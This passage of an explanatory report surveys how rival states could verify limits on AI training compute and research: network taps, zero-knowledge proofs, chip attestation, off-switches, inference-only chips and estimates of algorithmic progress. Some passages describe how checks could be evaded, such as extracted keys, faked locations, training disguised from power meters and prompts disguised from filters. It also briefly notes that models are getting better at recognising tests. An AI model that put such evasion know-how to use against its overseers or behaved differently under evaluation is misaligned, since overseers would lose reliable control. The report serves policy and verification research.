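*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes mainly verifying the size of this leak. All traffic from the prover's computers would pass through a device belonging to the verifier, which would record commitments to the encrypted data. From time to time, the verifier would choose an output at random, and the prover would have to show that a permitted computation, given the recorded inputs, predicts that output well.

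In information theory, if the permitted computation gave an output a probability of *p*, that output could carry −log₂ *p* bits of unexplained information. A token predicted with certainty carries none, one predicted with a probability of 93 per cent carries about 0.1 bits, and one predicted with a probability of 50 per cent carries one bit. To keep the total leak from the example's 200,000 chips under 1,000 bits a second, the average leak would have to fall to 0.0000025 bits per token, which would require almost perfect prediction.

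The verifier wouldn't need to know what a secret project might be doing, because its results would have to fit into the part of the output that permitted work couldn't explain. This is a major advantage over looking for known signs of training, which a new training method might not show. But a result short enough to fit in that unexplained part could still get out.

The paper proposes three ways to repeat the work without revealing it.

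- **The prover's computer in the verifier's enclosure.** The confidential data stays on a machine that belongs to the prover, while the verifier makes sure nobody outside can supply that machine with the expected answer.
- **The verifier's computer in the prover's enclosure.** The verifier can rely on the calculation, while the prover controls what leaves the enclosure.
- **A zero-knowledge proof.** The prover shows mathematically that the work was permitted, and the verifier's computers never handle the confidential data.

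### Could mathematics replace the sealed room?

A zero-knowledge proof convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing why. For example, a company could prove that a model whose weights match a particular hash gave a particular answer to a question, without showing the verifier the weights. Taps would still be necessary, because a proof about one recorded answer doesn't show that the record is complete.

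These proofs take a great deal of computing. A system called zkLLM needed 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 tokens once. At that speed, a chip can produce about 108 proofs a day, far too few if a company had to prove every answer.

Sampling makes the amount of computation more reasonable. Cankaya calculates that 100 chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If they all succeeded, the verifier could be 95 per cent confident that no more than 0.028 per cent of the day's requests broke the rules. Those 100 chips would be 0.05 per cent of a data centre with 200,000. A model 100 times larger would need about 1,000 chips for the same confidence, if the computation per proof continued to rise as slowly with model size as it did in zkLLM's tests. That assumption is optimistic, because frontier models are much larger than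 the ones in those tests.

Zero-knowledge proofs also face technical obstacles. They work with whole numbers, while AI chips use rounded decimals, so a proof may not reproduce the chips' exact output. Most existing proof systems reveal the model's architecture, which Anthropic won't routinely show even to METR. Cankaya therefore treats the proofs as a backup, to replace the sealed room if they improve enough.

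Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) are more hopeful in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. They argue that zero-knowledge proofs are impractical for frontier training because of how researchers have built them so far, not because of a fundamental limit. In their design, the developer commits to a training plan in advance and to intermediate results as the run goes on. A verifier observes the traffic between computers, and the developer proves that the calculations followed the plan. The design covers the first stage of training for one common type of model. If it worked at full scale, it would help verify the kind of work that is hardest to check by rerunning it.

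### A data centre that both sides have verified

Some rules require tests that go beyond repeating the prover's work. For example, under Plan A's capability ceiling, the United States might need to test a Chinese model on secret questions even though China wouldn't hand over the model.

Harack and colleagues propose a data centre dedicated to confidential checks, in addition to monitoring equipment at companies' ordinary sites. China and the United States would both verify the data centre's hardware and code. China could then load a model and the United States a test, and the data centre would release only the result they had agreed to share.

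Nuclear weapons experts have built much simpler systems for the same purpose. One, called CIVET, analyses radiation measurements from a warhead using jointly developed software and hardware that both sides can inspect. The inspectors receive only a yes-or-no answer and don't see the measurements, which could reveal how the warhead was built. An AI data centre would be far harder to verify because its chips are much more complicated.

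Cankaya thinks researchers should give very low priority to developing advanced chips that rival states both trust. The shared data centre might not need such chips, because each side could have its own trusted computers there. As in the sealed room, a result would be released only when both sides' computers agreed.

The two sides would also have to decide how many of these facilities to build. A single shared one would be easier to guard, but the prover would have to send confidential data to it. Putting a sealed room in every data centre would keep the data on site but create more places where it could leak. Security would have to be extremely strict in either case, because the verifier's computers would process the prover's secrets directly and even a leak of a few bits might matter.

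### What would the taps cost?

Taps at the edge of a data centre would be very cheap. Cankaya bases an estimate on a group of 256 Nvidia chips that produces 385,000 tokens a second. Each token takes about 250 bytes to send with its formatting, so the group sends less than one gigabit a second. At that rate, a data centre with 200,000 chips would send about 600 gigabits a second.

The real traffic might be much heavier, so Cankaya allows for 100 times as much. Handling it would take about 150 programmable chips at $5,000 each and 300 optical transceivers at $450 each, for a total of $885,000. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Colossus 1 data centre cost about $9.3 billion, so the taps would add less than 0.01 per cent to the cost of a data centre like that.

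That price covers only the parts. The parties would also have to pay for installation, guards, computers for repeating the work, and storage. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that storing a year's output from 100,000 chips would require up to 1,260 petabytes, or about €22.5 million of hard drives. The drives would cost many times more than the taps, but less than 1 per cent of the cost of the data centre. Removing the repetitive formatting from the output would considerably reduce the storage needed.

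Taps inside the data centre cost more because the connections there are much faster.

| Where the taps go | What they would capture | Share of the data centre's cost | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge of the data centre | Questions, answers, commands and files | Under 0.01% | No more than 100 times the estimated traffic; parts only |
| Connections to storage | Models and training data being loaded, and saved versions of models | About 0.3–0.5% | The taps can hash all the traffic |
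| Optical connections between chips | Updates to the weights and intermediate calculations | About 0.2–1.5% | The taps record random samples |

For a data centre costing $9.3 billion, taps between the chips would cost roughly $19 million to $140 million, depending on how close they were to the individual chips. These estimates assume that splitting the light would leave enough for the original connection to work, which Cankaya regards as unresolved.

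Light splitters don't work on the copper cables that connect chips inside a rack, so a verifier would need help from networking equipment makers to monitor them. Cankaya expects it to take at least a year before anyone could manufacture suitable taps. Manufacturers are also connecting more chips with copper, which will hide more of the internal traffic and make the taps at the edge more important.

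## Could the chips themselves prove or enforce compliance?

Network taps and sealed rooms let a verifier check a data centre's work without trusting its AI chips. Some researchers would rather build the checks into the chips, which could then sign statements about themselves, report their location or stop working unless authorised. The "hardwired pause", proposed in October 2026, goes further by having factories make only chips that can't usefully train a frontier model.

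### What can a chip prove today?

Nvidia's H100 can already sign a report on its own state, which is called attestation. Ansari (2026) describes the steps in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Each chip leaves the factory with secret keys fused into it. At startup, it checks the signature on its firmware, the low-level code that runs the hardware. It then signs the report, and a protected part of the server's main processor verifies it.

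Attestation supports confidential computing, which keeps data private while chips process it. A bank that rents chips, for example, could ask for the report before it sends any records. A treaty verifier would also need to know whether the customer's program is training a model, which a report on the chip and its firmware doesn't show. The verifier could approve certain programs in advance and ask for proof that the chips were running them, but Ansari thinks this still needs research. Ansari also finds that the H100's confidential computing suits small jobs on a single chip better than frontier training, which needs thousands of chips working together.

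A signature proves only that somebody with the key signed the statement. If the chips were Nvidia's, China would have to trust an American company to install the keys and sign the firmware honestly, even though the US government might secretly order it to do otherwise. The United States would have to trust a key inside a chip that a Chinese government laboratory could cut open. If the laboratory extracted the key, it could use an ordinary computer to sign false reports of compliance while the chip did something else. If the chips were Huawei's, the Chinese government might get the keys by asking the company for them.

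Ansari quotes a warning from RAND researchers that the H100's features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". He expects companies to rely mainly on software attacks, which existing protections can in principle resist. States can also rewire a chip's circuits with an ion beam, but doing this to thousands of chips one at a time would be economically implausible. A state would do better to plant a weakness in the design or at the factory, so that every chip had it.

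Ansari therefore wants chips that show signs of tampering, rather than chips that nobody can tamper with. Inspectors would still have to visit, open a sample of chips and look for damage.

### Where is the chip?

A chip that can sign messages can also help a verifier work out where it is. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. Since the signal has to travel both ways, the chip can be no farther away than

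distance = 200 km × delay in milliseconds ÷ 2.

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is within 500 km of the server. It can't be in Shanghai, about 3,800 km away, because an answer from there would take at least 38 milliseconds. Indirect cables and slow equipment lengthen the delay, so the chip is usually well inside the limit. The owner can delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer. These figures assume the signals travel by cable. Radio signals travel through air faster, at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious verifier would widen the limit to 750 km.

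Ansari cites an estimate by the researchers Brass and Aarne that such a system would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. It could warn a verifier that chips had left a declared site, which would help keep an inventory up to date.

The check locates the key, though, so if somebody copied the key onto a computer in Singapore, the chip itself could be anywhere. A chip that doesn't answer might be broken, unplugged or in a secret data centre. Brass and Aarne also describe "region locking", which would disable chips whose location nobody could confirm.

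Smuggling cases show why American officials might want these checks. *5G CATS* (2026), a paper on using 5G networks to authorise chips, reports that police arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a California server business, on 1 October 2026. The indictment alleges that more than $300 million worth of servers went to China through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork. In this and similar cases, investigators reconstructed the route months or years later from shipping and payment records, with no reports from the chips themselves.

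In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, a bill to require location checks on export-controlled chips within 180 days of becoming law. In November 2026, *5G CATS* still described US export controls as governing sales without verifying where the chips end up. Nvidia announced software in December 2025 that can show data centre owners where their chips are, but installing it is optional, so a smuggler would leave it out.

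### Chips that need permission to run

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes putting thousands of small security blocks on each chip, each controlling circuitry that the chip needs. A block generates a random number, and a regulator signs a licence containing it. The block checks the signature against a key built into its circuits and, if it is valid, adds to the chip's usage allowance. The allowance falls as the chip works. When it runs out, the block shuts off the circuitry it controls and the chip stops functioning. The owner can't reuse an old licence because each one matches a different random number.

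Ten thousand of the blocks, with 40,000 transistors each, would use only 0.5 per cent of the H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari suspects that blocks this small leave too little room for defences against attackers who measure the chip's power use or disturb its voltage.

Even a working off-switch would take time to stop a violation. If regulators renewed the licences twice a day, a government that broke the agreement just after a renewal would have 12 hours of computing left. In that time, 100,000 H100-equivalents at 40 per cent use would perform 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is above MIRI's limit.

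An off-switch also can't distinguish permitted work from forbidden work. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes adding a second, simpler processor beside the AI chip to address this. This "guarantee processor" would check the chip's work against agreed rules, and a secure enclosure around both would protect them from tampering. The British research agency ARIA commissioned the report.

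Suppose the rule is that no training run may exceed 10²⁴ FLOP. In the strongest version of the design, all data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor. This processor counts the operations and exchanges encrypted totals with the guarantee processors on other chips, so an owner can't hide a large run by splitting it across chips. When the total reaches the limit, the guarantee processors block the data and the run stops. The verifier doesn't need to see the model. The parties could later raise the limit, but only if enough of the governments or organisations named in advance approved.

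An enclosure that shows whether anyone has opened it is enough for checking what a chip did in the past. It can't guarantee what the chip will do in the future, because a government that openly leaves the agreement won't care about leaving evidence. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose that the enclosure permanently disable the chip if somebody tries to break in.

The guarantee processor could be built into the chip, or technicians could attach it to a chip already in use, perhaps by replacing the card that connects the chip to the network. A built-in processor would be more secure, because an attacker could disconnect an attached one more easily. Companies could also change the firmware or software of existing chips, which would be quickest but would rely on the chips' existing physical security.

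The designers are confident that some version is feasible, but according to Ansari, they warn that early versions may be less secure and that strong physical protection could take several years.

### Who would control the switch?

In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

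A country that depends on foreign chips has good reason to object to these features. If Washington alone could issue licences, it could shut down AI services across China during a dispute over Taiwan or trade. Even without an off-switch, a list of chip locations could help an enemy choose targets. Ansari expects many states to reject remote disablement for political reasons, however well it works, and notes that the IAEA can't switch off a country's reactors.

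The governments could share control by requiring several of them to sign each licence. With only the United States and China, either could still shut down the other's chips by refusing to sign. Adding more governments and deciding by majority would remove that veto, but then a majority could shut down either country's chips. Nobody has built a prototype that requires several governments to approve each training run, and its designers would have to decide what happens when a government doesn't answer. These objections are weaker for chips that only record their work. Retrofitted taps avoid many of the objections because each side can rely on its own equipment.

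### How ready are these methods?

Ansari rated 20 hardware-based methods on a four-point scale adapted from technology readiness levels, which engineers use to describe how close an invention is to practical use.

- **Currently deployable** methods have working prototypes or are already in use (levels 7 to 9).
- **Near-term** methods need engineering but no fundamental research (levels 4 to 6).
- Methods that **require R&D** are plausible but have no working prototype (levels 2 and 3).
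- **Speculative** methods are ideas without a clear way to build them (level 1).

Some methods have more than one rating because they come in several versions.

| Method | Ansari's rating | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Location checks using software and signal delay | Near-term | Dedicated equipment might fake a location |
| Attestation using existing commercial features | Near-term | Its designers didn't intend it to resist states |
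| Attestation secure against a state | Requires R&D | The owner can physically attack the chip |
| Counting operations on the chip | Requires R&D | Existing counters are for debugging and easy to reach through firmware |
| Guarantee processors | Requires R&D | No finished design for the processor and enclosure |
| Off-switches on the chip | Requires R&D | Chipmakers would need years to add them |
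| Approval of training runs by several governments | Speculative | No prototype |
| Limits on connections between chips, built into the chips | Speculative | New training methods need less communication |

Ansari based the ratings on a review of work published between 2022 and 2026 and didn't test the methods. Each rating reflects the most advanced version Ansari found, but where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious assessment. Another reviewer could therefore reasonably rate the same method differently.

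A method with the top rating may still fail against a cheat. Ansari considers it currently possible to classify workloads in cooperative data centres because software has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but nobody had systematically tested that software against people trying to disguise their work. Overall, the methods that a treaty between rivals would need most are also among the least developed.

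### Making chips that can't train

The hardwired pause would avoid much of this monitoring by having factories make inference-only chips instead of chips that can train frontier models. Governments would register and monitor the existing training chips, then phase them out as the new ones became available. More than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions proposed this in a working paper, according to an interview in Nautilus. Three of them, Barry Eichengreen, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, also explained it in Mint. The researchers think it could sustain a pause for a decade or more if both the United States and China wanted one and could verify each other's compliance.

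The verifier would no longer need to check what every new chip was computing. Hidden projects also couldn't get more powerful by diverting new training chips, and the pause would remove much of the growth in compute that shortens the response time in Gan's model.

But the verifier would need proof that the new chips can't usefully train models. The clearest example of such a chip is one with a model's weights built permanently into its circuits. The Canadian company Taalas makes one, the HC1, which runs Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B model. Taalas claims that it produces about 17,000 tokens a second, though AI Central's *Hardwired* notes that nobody had published independent tests. AMD said in August 2026 that it would buy Taalas, according to Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026).

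The HC1 can't retrain its main weights, but its owner can adjust its behaviour with small sets of extra weights called LoRA adapters. The model it runs has only eight billion parameters, and at the same density a model with a trillion would need about 125 chips. Companies have had little reason to build larger versions because they replace their best models often, but a pause would make a permanent model more attractive.

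A factory can put a new model into Taalas's design in about two months by changing two of the chip's roughly 100 metal layers, according to *AI baked into silicon*. This would let companies replace a model that turned out to be unsafe. But inspectors would need to check which weights went into each batch, because a government could use the same process to mass-produce a forbidden model.

Chips that can run many different models are harder to restrict. Training and inference both consist largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, and some training methods need only the calculations used in inference. A chip designed for inference, like the one OpenAI has made for its own use, may still be capable of training. The researchers want to restrict operations that training needs, and the chips could also be limited to approved models. A verifier would have to let skilled engineers try to get around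 those limits.

A restriction that makes one chip useless for training might still be inadequate for a whole country's supply, because the more chips there are, the slower each one must be. If each chip could train at 1 per cent of an H100's speed, ten million of them would have the training capacity of 100,000 H100s, provided their owner could connect them effectively.

Companies would also have to redesign the data centres that serve their customers. AI Central's *Tools For The Job* describes several new systems that use specialised chips to generate answers but rely on general-purpose processors to read the user's prompt. Many of those processors can also train models, so a hardwired pause would require replacing them.

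### Checking the factories

A complete halt in production would be fairly easy to check because, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, there are so few factories to watch. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that a new manufacturing method could change this.

Under the hardwired pause, however, the factories would keep working, making inference-only chips with much the same machines that made the old ones. Inspectors would have to compare the finished chips with the approved design and make sure that no other batches left the factory. This would probably be easier than finding a tiny backdoor, because making a chip that can train at full speed should require altering more than a few transistors.

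China's factories would need the same checks. Fithian says China can build the second-best type of lithography machine but still needs foreign components. If it became self-sufficient, withholding supplies wouldn't stop it from making training chips.

### How long would the old chips remain a risk?

All checks built into chips would take years to become effective. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chipmakers would need one to four years to add guarantee processors to their leading designs, and that chips without them would remain useful for frontier training for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The total would be 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of work. Ansari cites a similar estimate for counting operations on the chip, with 18 months to four years of development and then another four years before enough new chips were in use. Firmware and attached devices could be ready sooner but would give weaker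 protection.

Those estimates assume that companies keep buying faster chips, which make the old ones uncompetitive. A hardwired pause would stop that process. If nobody made better training chips, the old ones would remain the best available, and governments would have to remove or destroy them. If a government hid 300,000 H100-equivalents and a tenth of the remaining chips failed each year, about 105,000 would still work after ten years, enough for 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year.

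Fithian replies that advancing the frontier takes so many chips that it would be hard to pretend they were doing something else. He estimates that OpenAI used more than 100,000 for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra. But better methods would reduce the number needed. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that the compute required to reach a given capability falls by roughly a factor of three each year. If that continued for three years, a project could match the result of 100,000 chips with about 3,700. A pause might slow this progress, but it wouldn't undo what researchers had already learned.

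Until the old chips were gone, verifiers would also need to show that the declared ones were running only inference. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a power meter outside the chips can detect training hidden in declared inference when the chips work in sync. A cheat who knew about the meter could make the training harder to detect by varying the amount of real work in each step.

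The essay *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* sets a higher standard. Its author would be confident that a check would substantially slow secret training if it did any one of the following:

- accounted for more than 95 per cent of the chips' computation;
- wiped their memory every few minutes;
- reran enough of their output to reduce the capacity for hidden messages below 0.01 per cent.

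The author knew of no prototype that met any of these standards. Fithian says in the Nautilus interview that the verification tools are still in development and will probably take some time to become reliable.

Some training chips might remain even after the old stock was gone. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday suggest internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers could use these chips for declared work. Those sites would still need inspectors or monitoring equipment throughout the pause.

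## What would checks on computing power miss?

A limit on training compute works best against pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart focused much of *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* on this stage, partly because the size of a pre-training run roughly indicates how dangerous the model might be. They warned that later agreements might have to cover inference or post-training instead.

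Two 2026 proposals, Amodei's speed limit and IFP's conditional pacing, target AI systems that do AI research. Such a system might read earlier results, propose an idea, write the code, run a small experiment and try again. Most of this work is inference, and the experiments can be tiny compared with a frontier training run.

### Which kinds of work does a training limit catch?

| Work | Would a limit on the size of training runs catch it? | What else a verifier would need to know |
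|---|---|---|
| Large pre-training run | Yes, if it happens on monitored chips | How many operations the run used |
| Reinforcement learning on an existing model | Only if the rule counts it and adds repeated runs together | Which model the training started from, and all its later training |
| Small experiments | No, because each one is below the limit | How many there are and what they test |
| AI agents planning research and writing code | No, because this is inference | What the agents are working on |

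Checks on computing power could miss small experiments that lead to important new methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, a paper by Scher, cites an analysis of the new methods behind two large language models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3. Researchers had developed around half of those methods with fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or about 10²¹ FLOP. Eight H100 chips running at 50 per cent use can do that much computation in three days. MIRI's draft would let anyone keep twice as many chips unmonitored, and would require approval only for runs that use ten times as much computation.

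Monitored data centres have the same problem on a larger scale. At 40 per cent utilisation, 100,000 H100-equivalents could run about 3,500 experiments of 10²¹ FLOP in a day. Together the experiments would use 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than MIRI would allow for a single training run, but each would be far below that limit. An agreement could instead cap the total compute that a company uses for experiments, but the verifier would then have to distinguish experiments from other work on the same chips.

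Showing that the chips are doing only inference wouldn't prove that AI development had paused or slowed either. The verification company Amodo lists "This compute is only being used for inference and not training" as an example of a claim that could be verified. That claim would be true of a data centre full of AI agents designing the next model. The test in *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* has the same limitation, because it doesn't check what the inference is for.

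Reinforcement learning uses both inference and training. The model attempts a task many times, which is inference, and training then rewards the successful attempts. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* therefore warns that checks designed to detect training might hardly slow reinforcement learning, although its author later became more hopeful that stronger checks could be ready at short notice.

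If a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP applied to each training run separately, a company could keep improving an existing model through a series of smaller runs. Applying the limit to a model's total training would close this gap, but the verifier would then need a reliable history of every model, including those trained before the agreement.

### How quickly does a threshold become outdated?

If better algorithms and data cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of *g* each year, a capability that takes *C* FLOP today will take *C* ÷ *g*^*t* FLOP after *t* years. The table applies this to a capability that takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP today. Its last column assumes 50 per cent use of 16 H100-equivalents, the largest stock that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored.

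| Yearly gain in efficiency | FLOP needed after three years | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough | Time 16 chips would need after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 5.7 | 73 years |
| 6 times | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.5 | 9 years |
| 10 times | 5 × 10²³ | 2.7 | 2 years |
| 20 times | 6.3 × 10²² | 2.1 | 3 months |

If training algorithms become three times more efficient each year, MIRI's limit on computing power would prevent developers from matching today's best models for more than five years. If algorithms become twenty times more efficient each year, the limit would work for about two years, and a year later someone could train such a model on a few servers in an office. Researchers have published serious estimates across this range.

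The lowest of these rates comes from Ho and colleagues, who in 2024 studied pre-training in models released between 2012 and 2023. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. It measures the least compute anyone has needed to match an existing capability, which is the most relevant measure for a fixed threshold. For each level of capability, the analysis drew a line through the successive models that reached it with less compute than any before them. By the weighted average of the slopes, the compute needed fell by a factor of 60 a year; by the median, it fell by a factor of 16. The paper's forecast for the following year was a factor of about 20, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 200.

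In the online discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, critics suspected that a few inefficient models, such as xAI's Grok, had inflated its estimate of algorithmic progress. But the estimated rate was still 16 to 26 times a year at three capability levels that didn't include the suspect models. This answers that objection, though other errors could still make the estimate too high.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) arrives at about six times a year by a different method. It combines many tests into one capability score, *S*, and relates that score to training compute, *F*:

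*S* = *k* log *F* + *b*.

Here *k* is how much the score rises with more compute, and *b* reflects the quality of the algorithms and data. Among frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. With an average *k* of 0.168, the compute needed for the same score fell by a factor of

e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6.

The least reliable value is *k*, which comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models with four models in each. The second generation alone gives a fourfold yearly gain, while Llama 3.1 alone gives a twentyfold one. Across all three generations, the plausible range runs from no gain to a fiftyfold gain.

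Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay that gives its author's personal views, estimates algorithmic progress at about 10 times a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50. The author says the evidence is poor because companies rarely publish how much compute they used, tests become too easy within a year or two, and no estimate fully captures post-training. IFP uses at least 10 times a year. Other estimates are lower, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes Amodei's 2025 guess of about four times a year.

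Checks on computing power could also miss distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of its parent model's capabilities with 3 per cent of the training compute. Researchers usually count only the compute used to train the small model. If an agreement used the same count, anyone with access to a frontier model could produce a nearly equal one while staying well below the agreement's compute threshold. Distillation is much less useful for going beyond the best existing models, so it is a bigger threat to a ban on possessing dangerous capabilities than to a freeze on building more capable ones.

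Negotiators can't wait for a precise estimate, because the uncertainty is unlikely to shrink much soon. They could agree to lower the threshold regularly, but each reduction would subject more sites and more ordinary computing to checks. The alternative is to restrict research in order to slow the efficiency gains.

### Would a pause slow the gains by itself?

The table assumes that efficiency would keep improving at the same rate if training runs stopped growing, which may be wrong. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without the main improvements of the period, and could explain less than a tenfold gain. Improvements they hadn't tested accounted for less than another tenfold gain, so the total was below 100-fold.

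Much of the rest seems to come from methods that save more compute in larger training runs. The most important is the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design, the LSTM. According to Epoch AI's account of the experiments, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88 per cent of the gains they could explain (on a logarithmic scale) to this switch and a better way of balancing a model's size against its training data. On this account, companies that appeared to be steadily discovering better algorithms were mostly getting more out of two old discoveries by using more compute.

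Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates what this would mean for a pause. While compute grew at its historical rate, efficiency doubled about every 7 months. If training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months, or grown only 1.9 times a year. At that rate, the capability in the worked example would still need 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP after three years, and a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would keep it out of reach for almost a decade. Forethought concludes that a cap on training runs would be more effective than earlier estimates implied, so there would be less need to restrict research.

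The same argument counts against Plan A, which would let the largest training runs grow from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10³² by 2035 while slowing the search for better algorithms. Larger runs would make those algorithms easier to find, because a method that depends on scale gives a larger and more obvious advantage as runs grow. If nobody had invented the Transformer, even a badly built one would outperform an LSTM by a huge margin at today's scale, so somebody would probably notice.

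Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats compute for experiments as the main input to better algorithms. A pause that capped large training runs but let companies use the idle chips for experiments could lose some of the benefit that Forethought expects.

I put only moderate weight on the scale argument. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP from experiments of up to about 10¹⁸, and they didn't test better training data or post-training. Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily than scale would. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning probably also works better at larger scales, but acknowledges that the evidence is inconclusive. That is a large gap in the evidence, since automated research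 may rely heavily on reinforcement learning. A government that chose a cap without research restrictions would be relying on a finding from quite small models.

### Training across several sites

Scher and Thiergart wanted inspectors to visit smaller data centres too, because several sites can train one model together, which is called distributed training. This is harder than training at a single site, so companies have little reason to do it while they are free to build very large data centres. A government would have a much stronger reason if it were trying to hide a forbidden run.

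If an agreement exempted sites with up to 5,000 H100-equivalents, a site of that size could perform 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year at 40 per cent use. Eight such sites could complete a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year if they worked together with no loss of efficiency. If slow connections and delays wasted half their computing capacity, it would take 16. Each site would draw about five megawatts, too little for satellite searches to find it reliably.

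The efficiency lost by spreading training across sites affects how many sites a cheater needs, and perhaps how many people have to keep the secret. But that loss would have to be enormous before a limit on computing power at each site could replace a limit on the total. Verifiers therefore have to consider how many undeclared chips there might be in total, even if no single hidden site is likely to be large. They also have to add up related work on declared chips at different sites, which requires records that identify the model as well as the site.

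Training methods that exchange less data between sites would also weaken checks that rely on slow connections between groups of chips. Scher suggests that an agreement might therefore ban research on decentralised training, even if that research did not make models more capable.

### What does AI research leave to observe?

A ban on research is harder to check than a ban on large training runs because research needs so little equipment. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s in the world. But researchers leave other evidence when they write notes and code, hire colleagues, rent chips or publish. They are also rare, and the top group may be far smaller than MIRI's estimate of tens of thousands. *Article IX*, part of a draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes the head of an Amazon AI laboratory as saying in 2025 that he would trust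 fewer than 150 people to develop a frontier model with a huge compute budget.

Developers report that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. A secret group with a few servers could come up with promising methods, but it would need many more chips to learn which ones improve a frontier model.

If inspectors monitor most large clusters, a secret group will want to use one of them for its final training run. The review of training methods in MIRI's draft could then expose the group. The review wouldn't help if the group had a large hidden cluster.

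Scher's paper lists 28 measures in four groups. A few, such as teaching researchers the rules, would support verification without being checks themselves.

| Purpose | Number of measures | Examples | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding secret projects | 8 | Rewards for whistleblowers, intelligence work, international search warrants, sting operations | A project may need few people and few chips |
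| Monitoring declared organisations | 12 | AI review of code, resident auditors, advance registration of research plans | Inspectors must know that they are seeing all the work |
| Checking declared chips | 5 | Review of training methods, monitoring of what AI agents are asked to do, lists of approved models | Most of the technology needs more research |
| Keeping dangerous tools from spreading | 3 | Limits on AI systems that can do research, better protection of algorithms | An algorithm can be a small piece of knowledge that is easy to steal |

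Many of these measures have precedents. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Besides money, a state might need to offer asylum to a whistleblower's whole family. The US nuclear regulator has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which can't refuse. States were willing to sign this clause, but none has ever used it, so the convention doesn't show how a state would behave when inspectors arrived.

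For declared companies, Scher favours automated checks, including AI inspectors like those IFP suggests. Software could also scan the instructions given to AI agents and flag any forbidden research. Many companies already run such filters to catch misuse and could fairly easily extend them to AI research. Proving to a foreign government that the filter covers every chip would be much harder. Users might also disguise the work to get it past the filter.

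An agreement could reduce the need for this monitoring by keeping AI systems from becoming good at research. One of Scher's examples would limit computer code to 5 per cent of a model's training data and require the finished model to score below a set level on tests of AI research. The limit on code would be relatively clear-cut. The tests would give weaker assurance, because nobody can currently prove that a model lacks an ability, and models are getting better at recognising tests.

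A legal ban would also discourage research directly. Scher guesses that effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, because most people and investors avoid crimes that carry prison sentences, but calls this figure speculative. The figure also hardly applies to a government that orders its own researchers to continue.

Scher remains uncertain how easy a research ban would be to verify, and MIRI's summary of *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* calls the paper "early work". Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective at finding secret projects. They will become less effective as AI systems take over research, because a secret project may then need only chips and a copy of a capable model. Monitoring an AI system raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring a scientist, but the verifier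 has to know where the system is running.

A government could also use the monitoring to spy on critics or suppress legitimate science, which Scher regards as one of the main risks. Software that records everything a researcher types is more open to this abuse than whistleblower programmes are, especially if the definition of forbidden research is vague.

### Limits on results instead of activities

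Scher's paper deliberately leaves open which research an agreement would forbid. IFP comes closer to a definition, but offers its possible thresholds only as illustrations. Most of them concern what an AI system can do or has done:

- Models improve by more than a set amount over a given period.
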